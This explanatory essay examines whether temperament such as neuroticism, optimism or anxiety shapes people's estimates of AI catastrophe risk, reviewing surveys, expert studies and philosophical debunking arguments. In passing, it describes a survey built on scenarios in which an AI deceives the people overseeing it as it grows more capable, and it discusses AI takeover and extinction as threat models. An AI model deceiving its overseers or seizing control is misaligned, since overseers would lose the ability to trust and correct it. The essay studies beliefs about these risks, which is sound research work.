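# Does temperament predict beliefs about AI risk, and does it affect their accuracy?

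## The question and the argument behind it

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. Besides arguing about the technology, the two camps explain each other's views psychologically. The unworried call the worried anxious or gloomy, and are called wishful thinkers in denial. Psychologists have tested parts of these explanations by measuring whether optimism, pessimism, anxiety and depression go with particular views of AI, and whether such traits make people better or worse at judging what will happen. Philosophers have asked when the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it.

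The exchange became especially prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, answered that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Some of Hamiel's arguments were about the technology, such as that people who predict extinction never describe how it would happen. But he also spent a good part of the post on why people believe the prediction, saying that they have watched too many films about killer robots, live in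 bubbles and chase attention.

Others use clinical or religious language. The forum post *Paranoia, cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns* traces some people's fear of AI to obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke of "apocalyptic cults" in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. François Chollet, then at Google, also used the word "cults", but for both people who expect an AI paradise and people who expect doom.

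Some writers make the opposite charge. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist with clients who work on AI safety. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, they attribute much of the calm about AI to denial. When Ivanov's mother heard about the risks, she told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. He and Meindertsma also admitted that two sceptics could have the same conversation about people like them and find a lot to say. In *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Rosenberg accuses people who see AI as just another tech cycle of "wishful thinking", though they doubt AI's progress more than its dangers. Mind Matters (2026) objected that Rosenberg had treated disagreement as a coping mechanism.

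In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, recalls reading a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, following its argument about the loss of control over AI, and "somehow looking the other way". He had built his career on the technology, and he writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something destructive. His account is stronger evidence than an accusation from someone else, since he at least had access to his own thoughts, but it still relies on one person's memory of his motives.

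### The argument and its mirror image

Take away the insults, and both sides rely on the same short argument:

- Premise 1: Temperament shifts what people believe about AI risk.
- Premise 2: The shift has nothing to do with the truth about AI risk.
- Conclusion: A belief that temperament has shifted in this way deserves less confidence.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011) gives its general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*: a person's belief is unjustified because the process that explains it is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth. He lists pessimism, along with vanity and self-interest, among the familiar influences that distort belief.

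Kahane's first premise is much stronger than the everyday one. It requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing truth-tracking contributes to it. The everyday premise, Premise 1, says only that temperament *shifts* belief, so it supports only a partial discount. Suppose a gloomy woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, but would have said 20% with an average temperament and the same reading. If the argument works, it removes ten percentage points and leaves the other twenty, which rest on what she has read and thought. People who dismiss the worried as anxious usually treat the whole estimate as unfounded.

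The same argument applies to a cheerful man who says 2% but would have said 8% with an average temperament, and it implies that he should raise his estimate. Its premises aren't specific to gloom, and Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute can face a debunking explanation at once. Using the argument against only one side requires a further claim, for instance that gloom distorts judgment but cheerfulness doesn't. We also can't assume that the average temperament is unbiased. If most people are somewhat too hopeful, the woman's 30% may be more accurate than the 20% she would have given if she were more cheerful.

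The conclusion is also weaker than people often assume. Kahane stresses that showing someone holds a belief for a bad reason does not show that the belief is false. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes a related point about Coxon's post. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

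Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, because "nothing to do with the truth" can mean two things. It can mean that temperament is not evidence about AI, which is obviously correct, since a stranger's nervousness is no evidence about how an AI system will behave. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence this way, as a factor that has influenced a belief and does not bear on whether the belief is true. She treats whether the influence does any harm as a separate question, and argues that learning of one sometimes undermines a belief, but not always. The phrase can also mean that temperament does not lead people towards the truth, which is less clear. An anxious person might notice real dangers that calmer people miss, so anxiety could lead them towards the truth without being evidence about AI. Premise 2 is true only if this does not happen, and only evidence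 about how anxious and calm people actually judge risks could show that.

### What temperament is

Temperament means stable differences between people in what they tend to feel and expect. The traits that come up in arguments about AI are mainly optimism, pessimism, neuroticism, anxiety and proneness to depression. Psychologists measure these with questionnaires, and the wording of the items affects the results more than one might think.

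Dispositional optimism is a general expectation that good things will happen, and its opposite is dispositional pessimism. The usual measure is the Life Orientation Test. *Optimism/pessimism and associations with life event perceptions* (Ward and Chopik, 2025) lists the six scored items in the revised version, including "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best" and "If something can go wrong for me it will". Five of the six concern the respondent's own life and luck, and none mentions technology or the fate of humanity. A link between this score and beliefs about AI would therefore require a considerable generalization from "things go well for me" to "things will go well for everyone".

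Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often. It is one of the Big Five, the broad personality traits psychologists commonly use to describe people (the others are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness). In the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, people rate how well descriptions such as "gets nervous easily" fit them.

Trait anxiety is a narrower concept, meaning a lasting tendency to feel anxious. Its standard measure, the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, includes the item "I worry too much over something that really doesn't matter". A person who lies awake worrying about AI but thinks the worry is fully justified could honestly disagree with that item.

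The same inventory measures temperament separately from mood, which is how a person feels at the time of judging. In *Facing Anxiety, Growing Up*, a study of university students, participants rated how strongly they felt tense or calm "at this moment" on one set of twenty items, and how often they felt that way "in general" on another. Someone who is usually calm can still feel tense at a given moment. The distinction also matters in practice, because an experimenter can change someone's mood in ten minutes but not their temperament.

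Temperament also differs from illness. Everyone who fills in the trait-anxiety form gets a score between 20 and 80, whereas a clinical disorder is diagnosed from symptoms and how far they disrupt a person's life. *Dietary macronutrient intake according to sex and trait anxiety level*, which used the form on a large sample of adults, notes earlier work in which trait anxiety correlated highly with generalized anxiety disorder. But a high score does not by itself mean that a person is ill, and the forum post on paranoia treats fear of AI as illness without evidence about any particular person.

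Finally, a bleak view of one subject doesn't always come from a bleak temperament. A cardiologist may expect a patient to die within the year because of what the scans show. Ward and Chopik note that people can be optimistic overall and pessimistic about some domains. Meindertsma, who thinks AI is a grave danger, remarks that anyone who campaigns against it has to be a "really really optimistic type of person", since they must believe that their efforts could matter. High estimates of AI risk therefore don't establish whether most people who hold them are pessimists by temperament.

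### Attitude, worry and stated probability

Researchers who study beliefs about AI risk measure different things. Some measure attitude to AI, meaning how favourably a person regards it, by asking how far respondents agree with statements like "AI will do more good than harm". Some measure worry, meaning how much the thought of AI troubles a person. Others ask respondents for their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, known half-jokingly as p(doom).

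One person can score high on one of these and low on another. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, and would presumably score as favourable on an ordinary attitude questionnaire. But he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Meindertsma thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared. Then he saw the AI model GPT-4, pictured how things might go wrong in his own life, and cried every few days for about two months. By his account, the danger came to feel more real, though he had believed in it long before. The reverse is common in air travel, where many people feel afraid even though they would put the chance of a crash at almost nothing.

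Worry about AI is common enough that therapists now hear about it in their routine work. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career and hears about it even from clients outside the technology industry. Her account doesn't show what probability those clients would put on the risk.

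The distinction between worrying about AI and estimating the probability of harm matters for premise 1. Neuroticism is partly a tendency to worry, so a finding that neurotic people worry more about AI comes close to repeating the definition. A finding that they give higher probabilities would be more informative.

Stated probabilities are also hard to compare because people attach them to different events. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, while Amodei's is for things going very badly, which includes far more outcomes. Hamiel, looking at a survey chart that combined extinction with human disempowerment, remarked that his own p(doom) is above zero if disempowerment counts. Axios adds that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Two people of identical temperament could give very different numbers because they had different questions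 in mind.

### What a correlation shows

Nearly all the evidence on premise 1 consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 1 they rise and fall together exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. The square of *r* is the share of variance the two measures have in common, which is roughly how much of the variation between people on one measure goes with their variation on the other.

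Optimism is stable enough to be called a temperament, though a person's level of optimism can change. *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that four groups of students retook the Life Orientation Test after intervals of 4 to 28 months. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.79, meaning they shared 31% to 62% of their variance. These correlations are high by the standards of personality research.

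At the other end, Ward and Chopik asked 929 students how much various life events would change someone's personality. Pessimism correlated at −0.085 with the belief that a death in the close family would do so. With that many students the result is statistically significant, but the shared variance is only 0.7%. Someone guessing from the trait alone which of two random people scores higher on the belief would be right 50 times in 100 if there were no correlation, about 53 times with a correlation of this size, and about 60 times with one of 0.3 (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve). A researcher can therefore truthfully report that a trait "predicts" a belief even when the trait is little help in guessing what any individual believes.

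A correlation between temperament and belief also doesn't show which affects the other. Premise 1 requires temperament to affect belief, but belief can also affect feeling. The Decoder quotes members of PauseAI's online chat who describe "months of grief" and trouble sleeping and eating because of what they expect from AI, and both LeCun and Chollet complain that predictions of doom make people anxious and depressed. If they are right, some of the anxiety that a survey finds among people worried about AI is a result of their beliefs. Both effects may be present in Ivanov's case. He describes himself as a somewhat anxious person, had panic attacks after reading a conversation with LaMDA, a Google language model, and thinks he would feel less of an urge to act if he were less anxious. A questionnaire that he filled in afterwards could not separate the anxiety he already had from the anxiety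 caused by his beliefs about AI.

### Why an AI catastrophe is a hard case

Premise 2 is also difficult to test because it requires comparing beliefs with what happens. This is routine for weather forecasts. Researchers can collect hundreds of them and check whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance (calibration), whether wet days got higher probabilities than dry ones (discrimination), and whether the forecasts were consistently too high or too low (lean).

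Nobody can yet measure the accuracy of p(doom) estimates by comparing them with outcomes. The event has not occurred, there is only one world to observe, and extinction would leave no one to make the comparison. Survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against a 2026 forecast that gave a 12% chance of extinction within the decade, because that forecast also gave survival an 88% chance. The underlying problem, as Bengio points out, is that people have no past experience of machines more intellectually capable than themselves, and so no statistics on what is safe.

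To study whether gloomy or cheerful people judge AI risk more accurately, researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with known answers and forecasts about elections, wars and AI benchmarks whose outcomes are now known. It is uncertain how well accuracy on these questions predicts accuracy about an unprecedented catastrophe.

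## What surveys of the public show about personality and views of AI

In the past few years, psychologists have run about a dozen surveys that compare people's personality scores with their views of AI. In most of them, people higher in neuroticism viewed AI slightly less favourably. The correlations are small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and hardly any of the surveys included a question about how probable an AI catastrophe is. They therefore weakly support premise 1 as a claim about attitudes but barely test it as a claim about p(doom).

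### Neuroticism and attitude to AI

Sindermann, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance and Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 367 adults in Germany and 879 in China, where nearly all the participants were students. They completed the Big Five Inventory and a five-item questionnaire that measures acceptance and fear of AI separately. Neuroticism correlated with fear of AI at 0.14 in both countries. Its correlations with acceptance were weaker, at −0.04 in Germany and −0.09 in China.

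Neither correlation is very secure, although two identical figures from such different countries look like a successful replication. The researchers tested ten correlations in each country, so one could easily pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. After they corrected for this, the Chinese correlation was still significant but the German one was not. When they also accounted for age, gender and the other relevant traits, neuroticism's own contribution in China fell to 0.08, just short of significance.

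The largest survey comes from Japan. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated a standard questionnaire, the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which scores positive and negative attitudes separately. They gave it to 3,689 adults in March 2025. Neuroticism correlated at −0.17 with positive attitudes and at 0.14 with negative ones. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on openness and conscientiousness but match on neuroticism. In Poland, Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, found a correlation of −0.11 between neuroticism and a favourable attitude to AI among 922 adults.

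Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, expected the same result in the United States but didn't find it. They wrote a twelve-item questionnaire covering what people think of AI, how they feel about it and how they intend to behave towards it, and gave it to 298 people along with the Big Five Inventory. The correlation between neuroticism and a favourable attitude was only −0.07, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because with 298 people the 95% confidence interval (the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about −0.18 to 0.04. That range includes both zero and a link as strong as the Japanese one.

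Several smaller studies compared people in the United Kingdom with people in Arab countries. In *Do Personality Traits Impact the Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence?*, Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2024) found that neuroticism was related to attitudes toward AI in their British sample. In *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025) suspected that asking about AI in general might hide stronger links. They gave 316 British and 323 Arab participants scenarios that varied in whether the user could choose an alternative to AI and whether other people had accepted it. More neurotic participants were more fearful, but the scenarios made little difference, and personality mattered less than the researchers had expected.

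*The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports a correlation of −0.26 between neuroticism and negative attitudes among 253 medical students in China, so the more neurotic students were less negative about AI, the opposite of the usual finding. Also unusually, negative attitudes rose with agreeableness, though they fall with it in the larger Chinese and Japanese surveys, and openness went with both more positive and more negative attitudes. Medical students may be different, or the "negative" score may be reversed. Some AI questionnaires reverse their negative items, so that a high number means a tolerant attitude. All of these results would make sense if this one did, but this is only a guess. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports the usual direction, with more negative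 attitudes among the more neurotic students.

The table lists the correlations for neuroticism, with those for agreeableness beside them for comparison.

| Survey | Sample | View of AI | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298, United States | Favourable attitude | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Sindermann and colleagues | 367, Germany | Fear | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| | | Acceptance | −0.04 | −0.07 |
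| | 879, China | Fear | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| | | Acceptance | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3,689, Japan | Negative attitude | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| | | Positive attitude | −0.17 | 0.21 |
| Talik | 922, Poland | Favourable attitude | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* | 253, China | Negative attitude | −0.26 | 0.33 |
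| | | Positive attitude | −0.04 | 0.19 |

No published meta-analysis seems to pool these correlations. A crude average of the correlation between neuroticism and negative views of AI is about 0.12, weighting each sample by its size and using the fear or negative score where a survey has two. The Japanese survey supplies more than half of the respondents, and without it the average is about 0.08. Reversing the medical students' result would raise both figures to between 0.13 and 0.14. None of these samples is a random draw from the world's population, so the average indicates only the rough size of the correlation.

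### How much a correlation of 0.14 matters

Suppose that neuroticism and fear of AI both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.14. Of the people who are above the median on one, the share who are also above the median on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(0.14)/π ≈ 0.545, or about 54.5%.

If 1,000 people are split at the median for neuroticism, about 272 of the 500 more neurotic people will fear AI more than the median person does, compared with about 228 of the 500 calmer people. Guessing that someone who fears AI more than most is also more neurotic than most would therefore be right between 54 and 55 times in 100, while a random guess would be right 50 times.

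The effect also looks small on the 0-to-10 scale that Sindermann and colleagues used to measure fear of AI. A German participant who was more neurotic than about 84% of the sample would, on average, have scored only 0.3 points higher than one of average neuroticism. The gap in acceptance of AI between China (average 6.5) and Germany (4.3) was far larger. Average fear was 4.1 in both countries, so accepting AI and fearing it aren't simply opposites. The samples also differed in age and education, so not all of the gap in acceptance is due to country. Still, which sample a person belonged to predicted their acceptance of AI much better than their neuroticism did.

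One reason not to dismiss the correlation altogether is that questionnaires are noisy, which makes any real link look weaker than it is. The Chinese fear scale was especially noisy, with a reliability of 0.55, where 1 would mean that its items were perfectly consistent with each other. The standard correction in psychology divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. It raises the German figure from 0.14 to about 0.18 and the Chinese one to about 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 would raise the 54.5% above to 57%.

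Small correlations also matter more at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.14, about 15% of the most neurotic tenth of people would also be in the tenth who fear AI most, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. If the people who post about human extinction come from the most fearful tenth, very neurotic people could be about 50% more common among them than in the general public. Even then, around 85% of the people posting would not be in the most neurotic tenth, so it would usually be wrong to attribute a particular poster's fear to high neuroticism.

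### Optimism and "pessimism aversion"

Some people call those who worry about AI "pessimists", but researchers have studied optimism and pessimism much less than neuroticism. Talik's Polish survey comes closest to a direct test. Talik also measured positive orientation, a general tendency to see the good in oneself, one's life and one's future, which combines self-esteem, life satisfaction and optimism. Positive orientation correlated at 0.15 with a favourable attitude to AI. The questionnaire gives one score for all three components, so the result doesn't show whether optimism accounts for the link or whether people who are content with their lives also have fewer complaints about AI.

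Talik also argued that neurotic people like AI less because neuroticism lowers their positive orientation. In his model, each extra point of neuroticism went with a drop of 0.35 points in attitude toward AI, on a scale from 4 to 40. When he added positive orientation to the model, the drop shrank to 0.17 and was no longer significant. But he measured everything at the same time, and positive orientation and neuroticism correlate at −0.43, so including either one in the model would shrink the apparent effect of the other. The data fit about as well if low positive orientation raises neuroticism, which in turn lowers a person's opinion of AI. The two traits together accounted for only 3% of the variance in attitude.

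Researchers have also tried to measure the trait that people worried about AI attribute to those who aren't. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 543 people from several countries on "AI pessimism aversion", defined as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. This is close to the denial that Meindertsma and Ivanov described. Scores overlapped strongly with answers to single questions about how positively or negatively people regard AI, so a high score may mean little more than that a person likes AI. Whether someone's optimism is excessive also depends on how dangerous AI is, which no personality questionnaire can establish.

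In the same survey, the researchers expected people who dislike taking risks to score lower on pessimism aversion, because the future of AI is so uncertain, but found that risk aversion and pessimism aversion were more or less independent. If views of AI mostly reflected how cautious people are in general, the two ought to be related.

No published study seems to have compared scores on the Life Orientation Test, or on a trait-anxiety questionnaire, with a stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The claim that people have a high p(doom) because they are pessimists is therefore an extrapolation from weak correlations between other traits and answers to a different kind of question.

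### Questions about catastrophe

A few surveys did ask about disaster. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, asked a sample of Americans whether AI is very bad and whether it will take over the world. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that the 402 participants took part in June 2023 and that a randomly chosen half talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. Most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements. More neurotic and lonelier people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, and more agreeable people and those more familiar with technology had more favourable ones.

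Despite the title, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and weren't asked for a probability. The link with neuroticism may therefore only reflect how much people worry. Neurotic and calm people might still give the same probabilities if asked.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that more extraverted women were less inclined to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, as measured by a set of questionnaire items. The authors suggest this is because outgoing people find new experiences exciting, but they note that earlier research had linked *introversion* to more favourable views of AI. Because the direction of the effect differs between studies, it is hard to draw conclusions about extraversion.

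A survey of 325 people came closest to measuring p(doom), because it asked for probabilities. Participants read scenarios from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence in which an AI deceives the people in charge of it as it becomes more intelligent. They rated how plausible each scenario was and estimated its probability. The researchers were mainly interested in the Dark Triad, three traits that psychologists associate with harming or exploiting others: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, these traits were related to how seriously they took the scenarios. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how people saw the risks of present-day AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five.

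The only survey of the public that asked for probabilities found that they were most clearly linked to a person's readiness to deceive and exploit others, which is not what people usually mean by "doomer". This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Stein and colleagues also measured the Dark Triad, and none of its three traits predicted general attitude to AI once they controlled for the Big Five. The two results could differ because the surveys asked different questions. A person can find AI useful and still expect it to lie. The probabilities in the first survey are also not estimates of p(doom), because deception by AI is a step in many catastrophe scenarios but not itself a catastrophe.

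### When both questionnaires measure anxiety

The largest figures for neuroticism come from Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users’ Well‑Being and the Role of Personal Factors*. They surveyed 281 people in the United Kingdom and 281 in the Gulf states about what AI does for their well-being. After allowing for the other traits, age, gender and skill with AI, neuroticism had standardized coefficients of −0.27 in the British sample and −0.23 in the Gulf sample. These are about twice the size of most correlations in the table, though a standardized coefficient isn't exactly the same as a correlation.

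The researchers' questions probably explain much of the difference. They took a general well-being questionnaire and changed only its introduction, so that participants thought about AI before rating how often they feel various things. Neurotic people feel bad more often than other people do, so they would probably report worse feelings when thinking about AI, but also when thinking about their job or the dentist. Asking the same people the same questions about an unrelated technology, such as dishwashers, would show how much of the −0.27 is specific to AI.

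Ordinary attitude questionnaires have a milder form of the same problem. The negative half of the scale that Yamaguchi and colleagues used includes "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". An anxious person is likely to agree with that more readily than a calm person with the same beliefs. Other items in that half are about beliefs, such as that AI makes many errors, that people use it to spy on others, or that it might take control of people. The responses are added together, so someone who expects a takeover can get the same score as someone who is annoyed about surveillance and wrong answers.

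Neuroticism was slightly more closely related to the positive half of the Japanese scale (−0.17) than to the negative half (0.14). The positive half includes statements such as "Artificial Intelligence can provide new economic opportunities for this country", which people can accept or reject without feeling much, so neuroticism should have had little to do with it if the link arose only because both questionnaires ask about anxiety. Sindermann and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the link mostly confined to fear. Overlap between the questionnaires therefore explains part of the link, but nobody knows how much.

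The results are also harder to interpret because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. When Stein and colleagues analysed their own questionnaire, about 21% of the variance its items shared came from whether the wording was positive or negative, rather than from people's views of AI. An effect of that size could easily create or hide a correlation of 0.1.

*AI anxiety*, which some researchers measure with its own scale, is different from neuroticism or trait anxiety. Ayed, Abu Ejheisheh and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, gave such a scale to 264 nursing students in Palestine and found a correlation of 0.66 with negative attitudes to AI. The scale asks about anxiety over AI in particular, such as the fear that it will replace workers, so the correlation mostly means that people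 who are nervous about AI also view it negatively. It doesn't show whether they are anxious in general. The exact figure also deserves some caution, because the paper reports an average of 25.7 on a set of questions with a maximum score of 25.

### Whether belief causes the anxiety

All of these surveys measured personality and views of AI at the same time, so none of them can show which affects the other. Sindermann and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider it reasonable to assume that personality shapes people's first attitudes to AI and not the reverse, because personality is so stable. The assumption is probably right for their own data. They finished the paper in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few people in Germany or China would have worried enough about AI to raise their neuroticism scores.

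The assumption is weaker for surveys done since then, when beliefs about AI could have changed some people's scores. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* reports interviews with students who said such beliefs had made them less optimistic. "I want to be an optimist here but I can't be," said one, who remembered being more hopeful and now wondered whether this was the end for humanity. Another despaired because people are no match for AI. Both might now score as pessimists on an optimism questionnaire, though by their own account their beliefs about AI came before their pessimism.

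Interviews like these show that the reverse effect can occur, but not how common it is. If it is common, temperament has even less influence on belief than the correlations suggest. A better study would take people who filled in personality questionnaires before 2020, when most had hardly thought about AI, and ask for their p(doom) now. Experiments that alter people's mood can also establish the direction of cause, but only for passing feelings.

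Experience with AI may also explain part of the link between personality and attitude. In Japan, people who used generative AI more often each week had more positive attitudes, with a correlation of 0.31. In the survey by Liebherr and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more skilled with AI thought it did more for their well-being. If neurotic people are slower to try new technology, some of their dislike could come from unfamiliarity, but it is just as possible that they avoid AI because they dislike it.

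### Trust

In the American survey, by Stein and colleagues, the best predictors of attitudes to AI were agreeableness and conspiracy mentality, which is a general readiness to believe that secret groups are behind important events and that the authorities hide the truth. Agreeable people had a more favourable attitude to AI (a correlation of 0.22), and people with a strong conspiracy mentality had a less favourable one (−0.22). Both links remained in a model that included age, gender and all the personality traits. In that model, neuroticism was linked to a slightly more favourable attitude, though its coefficient could easily have been zero. Neurotic people in this sample tended to be much less agreeable (a correlation of −0.53), so some of the apparent effect of anxiety in other surveys may be an effect of low agreeableness. The Chinese figures fit this idea, because there agreeableness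 still predicted fear of AI after neuroticism had dropped below significance.

The researchers attribute these findings to trust. Hardly anyone can check what an AI system will do, so people rely on their opinion of the companies and governments behind it. Agreeable people tend to think well of others, unlike people who suspect conspiracies. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is uneven, since agreeableness had almost no connection with attitudes toward AI in the German and Polish samples.

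Yamaguchi and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.62, between trust in AI's usefulness to society and positive attitudes to AI, but the two are nearly the same thing, so this figure has the same defect as the one for AI anxiety. Conspiracy mentality is a better test of distrust because it is about governments and secret organizations, not AI. It accounts for about 5% of the variance in the American participants' attitudes, compared with 0.5% for neuroticism.

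Premise 2 holds up differently for distrust than for anxiety, because whether AI companies are honest about their systems, and whether governments could stop them, affects how dangerous the systems are. If a woman doubts a company's safety claims because it has misled the public before, she has a reason for her view of AI. Calling her "distrustful" is accurate, but it isn't grounds to discount what she thinks. A man who believes that every institution lies about everything would have reached the same view whatever the company had done. The conspiracy questionnaire covers governments and organizations in general, so it can't distinguish these two kinds of distrust. Stein and colleagues caution that objections to AI "are not necessarily unjustified".

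## Whether temperament explains disagreement among experts and forecasters

The surveys of the public hardly ever asked for the probability of a catastrophe, but surveys of AI researchers and forecasters often do. These expert surveys rarely include a personality questionnaire, though, and no published study seems to have measured both temperament and p(doom) in the same experts. The evidence on premise 1 is therefore indirect here too. Some researchers have measured the personality of people who work on AI risk, and others have looked for signs of general pessimism in how people answer unrelated questions. The most detailed evidence comes from 22 people who spent two months trying to work out why their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

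### Personality surveys of people concerned about AI

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. In 2018, about 1,600 of them answered personality questions in a survey of the movement. The men scored below the general population on neuroticism, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40, although some people had predicted that effective altruists would be unusually neurotic. The questionnaire had only two items for each trait, but the analysts compared members with people of the same age and sex.

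Survey respondents also rated which causes the movement should put first. The analysts compared each person's ratings of long-term causes (AI, pandemics, nuclear security and other existential risks) with their ratings of global poverty and mental health. No link between neuroticism and favouring either group remained once they allowed for age and sex. People who were less inclined to take someone else's perspective favoured the long-term causes slightly more. Someone can put AI first because so few people work on it, rather than because they think catastrophe is likely, and the analysts didn't relate any trait to p(doom).

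*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the opposite result for neuroticism. Berg and colleagues, who work at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The respondents scored above the general population on four of the Big Five traits, and the difference was largest for neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety.

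AE Studio's comparison is less reliable than the one in the 2018 survey. The alignment researchers were mostly men under 30, while the "general population" was the whole sample from the paper that validated the questionnaire, which appears to have included only Brazilians. AE Studio also gave a personality questionnaire to about 250 effective altruists, who also scored higher on neuroticism than those surveyed in 2018. Some of the difference between the two surveys therefore probably comes from the questionnaires or how participants were recruited.

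AE Studio's survey also measured optimism as a trait, with items such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". The people who ran alignment organizations included a cluster of extreme optimists. This fits Meindertsma's remark about the optimism of campaigners against AI, and fits less well with the idea that the field consists of gloomy people. Respondents were also more hopeful about making progress in time than they expected their colleagues to be, even though more than 60% of them supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

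Berg and colleagues then tested whether they could predict a researcher's opinions from personality and moral values. Their random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules, did better than chance. This shows that some of the measured characteristics are associated with some of the opinions, but not that temperament matters much. The most useful predictor of support for a pause was how highly a researcher valued liberty. Berg and colleagues reported no link between any trait and p(doom). The anonymized data are public, so anyone could check whether the more neurotic researchers were more supportive of a pause.

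### What a group's average can show

To find out whether a trait affects a belief within a group, researchers have to compare members of the group with each other. Even if alignment researchers are more neurotic than the public, that wouldn't show that neuroticism raises their estimates of AI risk. The more neurotic researchers would also have to give higher estimates than their calmer colleagues. Emergency doctors, for example, probably think motorcycles are more dangerous than most people do. If they were also calmer than most people, that wouldn't show that calmness makes people afraid of motorcycles. The doctors learned about the danger through their job, and calm people may be better at keeping that job.

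Effective altruists' low neuroticism scores show that a community can take AI risk very seriously without being neurotic on average, but its more neurotic members could still be the more worried ones.

The correlations from the public surveys allow a rough estimate of how much a group difference could matter. If a group is 0.4 standard deviations more neurotic than the public, and neuroticism correlates with fear of AI at 0.14, then the difference in neuroticism would make the group about 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations more fearful. The average member would move from the 50th percentile of fear to the 52nd. This assumes that the whole correlation exists because neuroticism causes fear, which favors premise 1.

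A simpler reason for alignment researchers' high estimates of AI risk is that people who think AI is harmless, whatever their temperament, seldom choose careers making it safe.

### The general factor of doom

If general pessimism drives what people say about AI, those who answer one question gloomily should tend to answer logically unrelated questions gloomily too. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) proposed looking for this pattern. He had read a survey in which the climate experts who expected the worst damage, and had the least faith in current efforts, were also more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). He would have expected them to be more interested in a backup plan. He guessed that the experts had first decided how bad the whole subject was and then answered each question to match.

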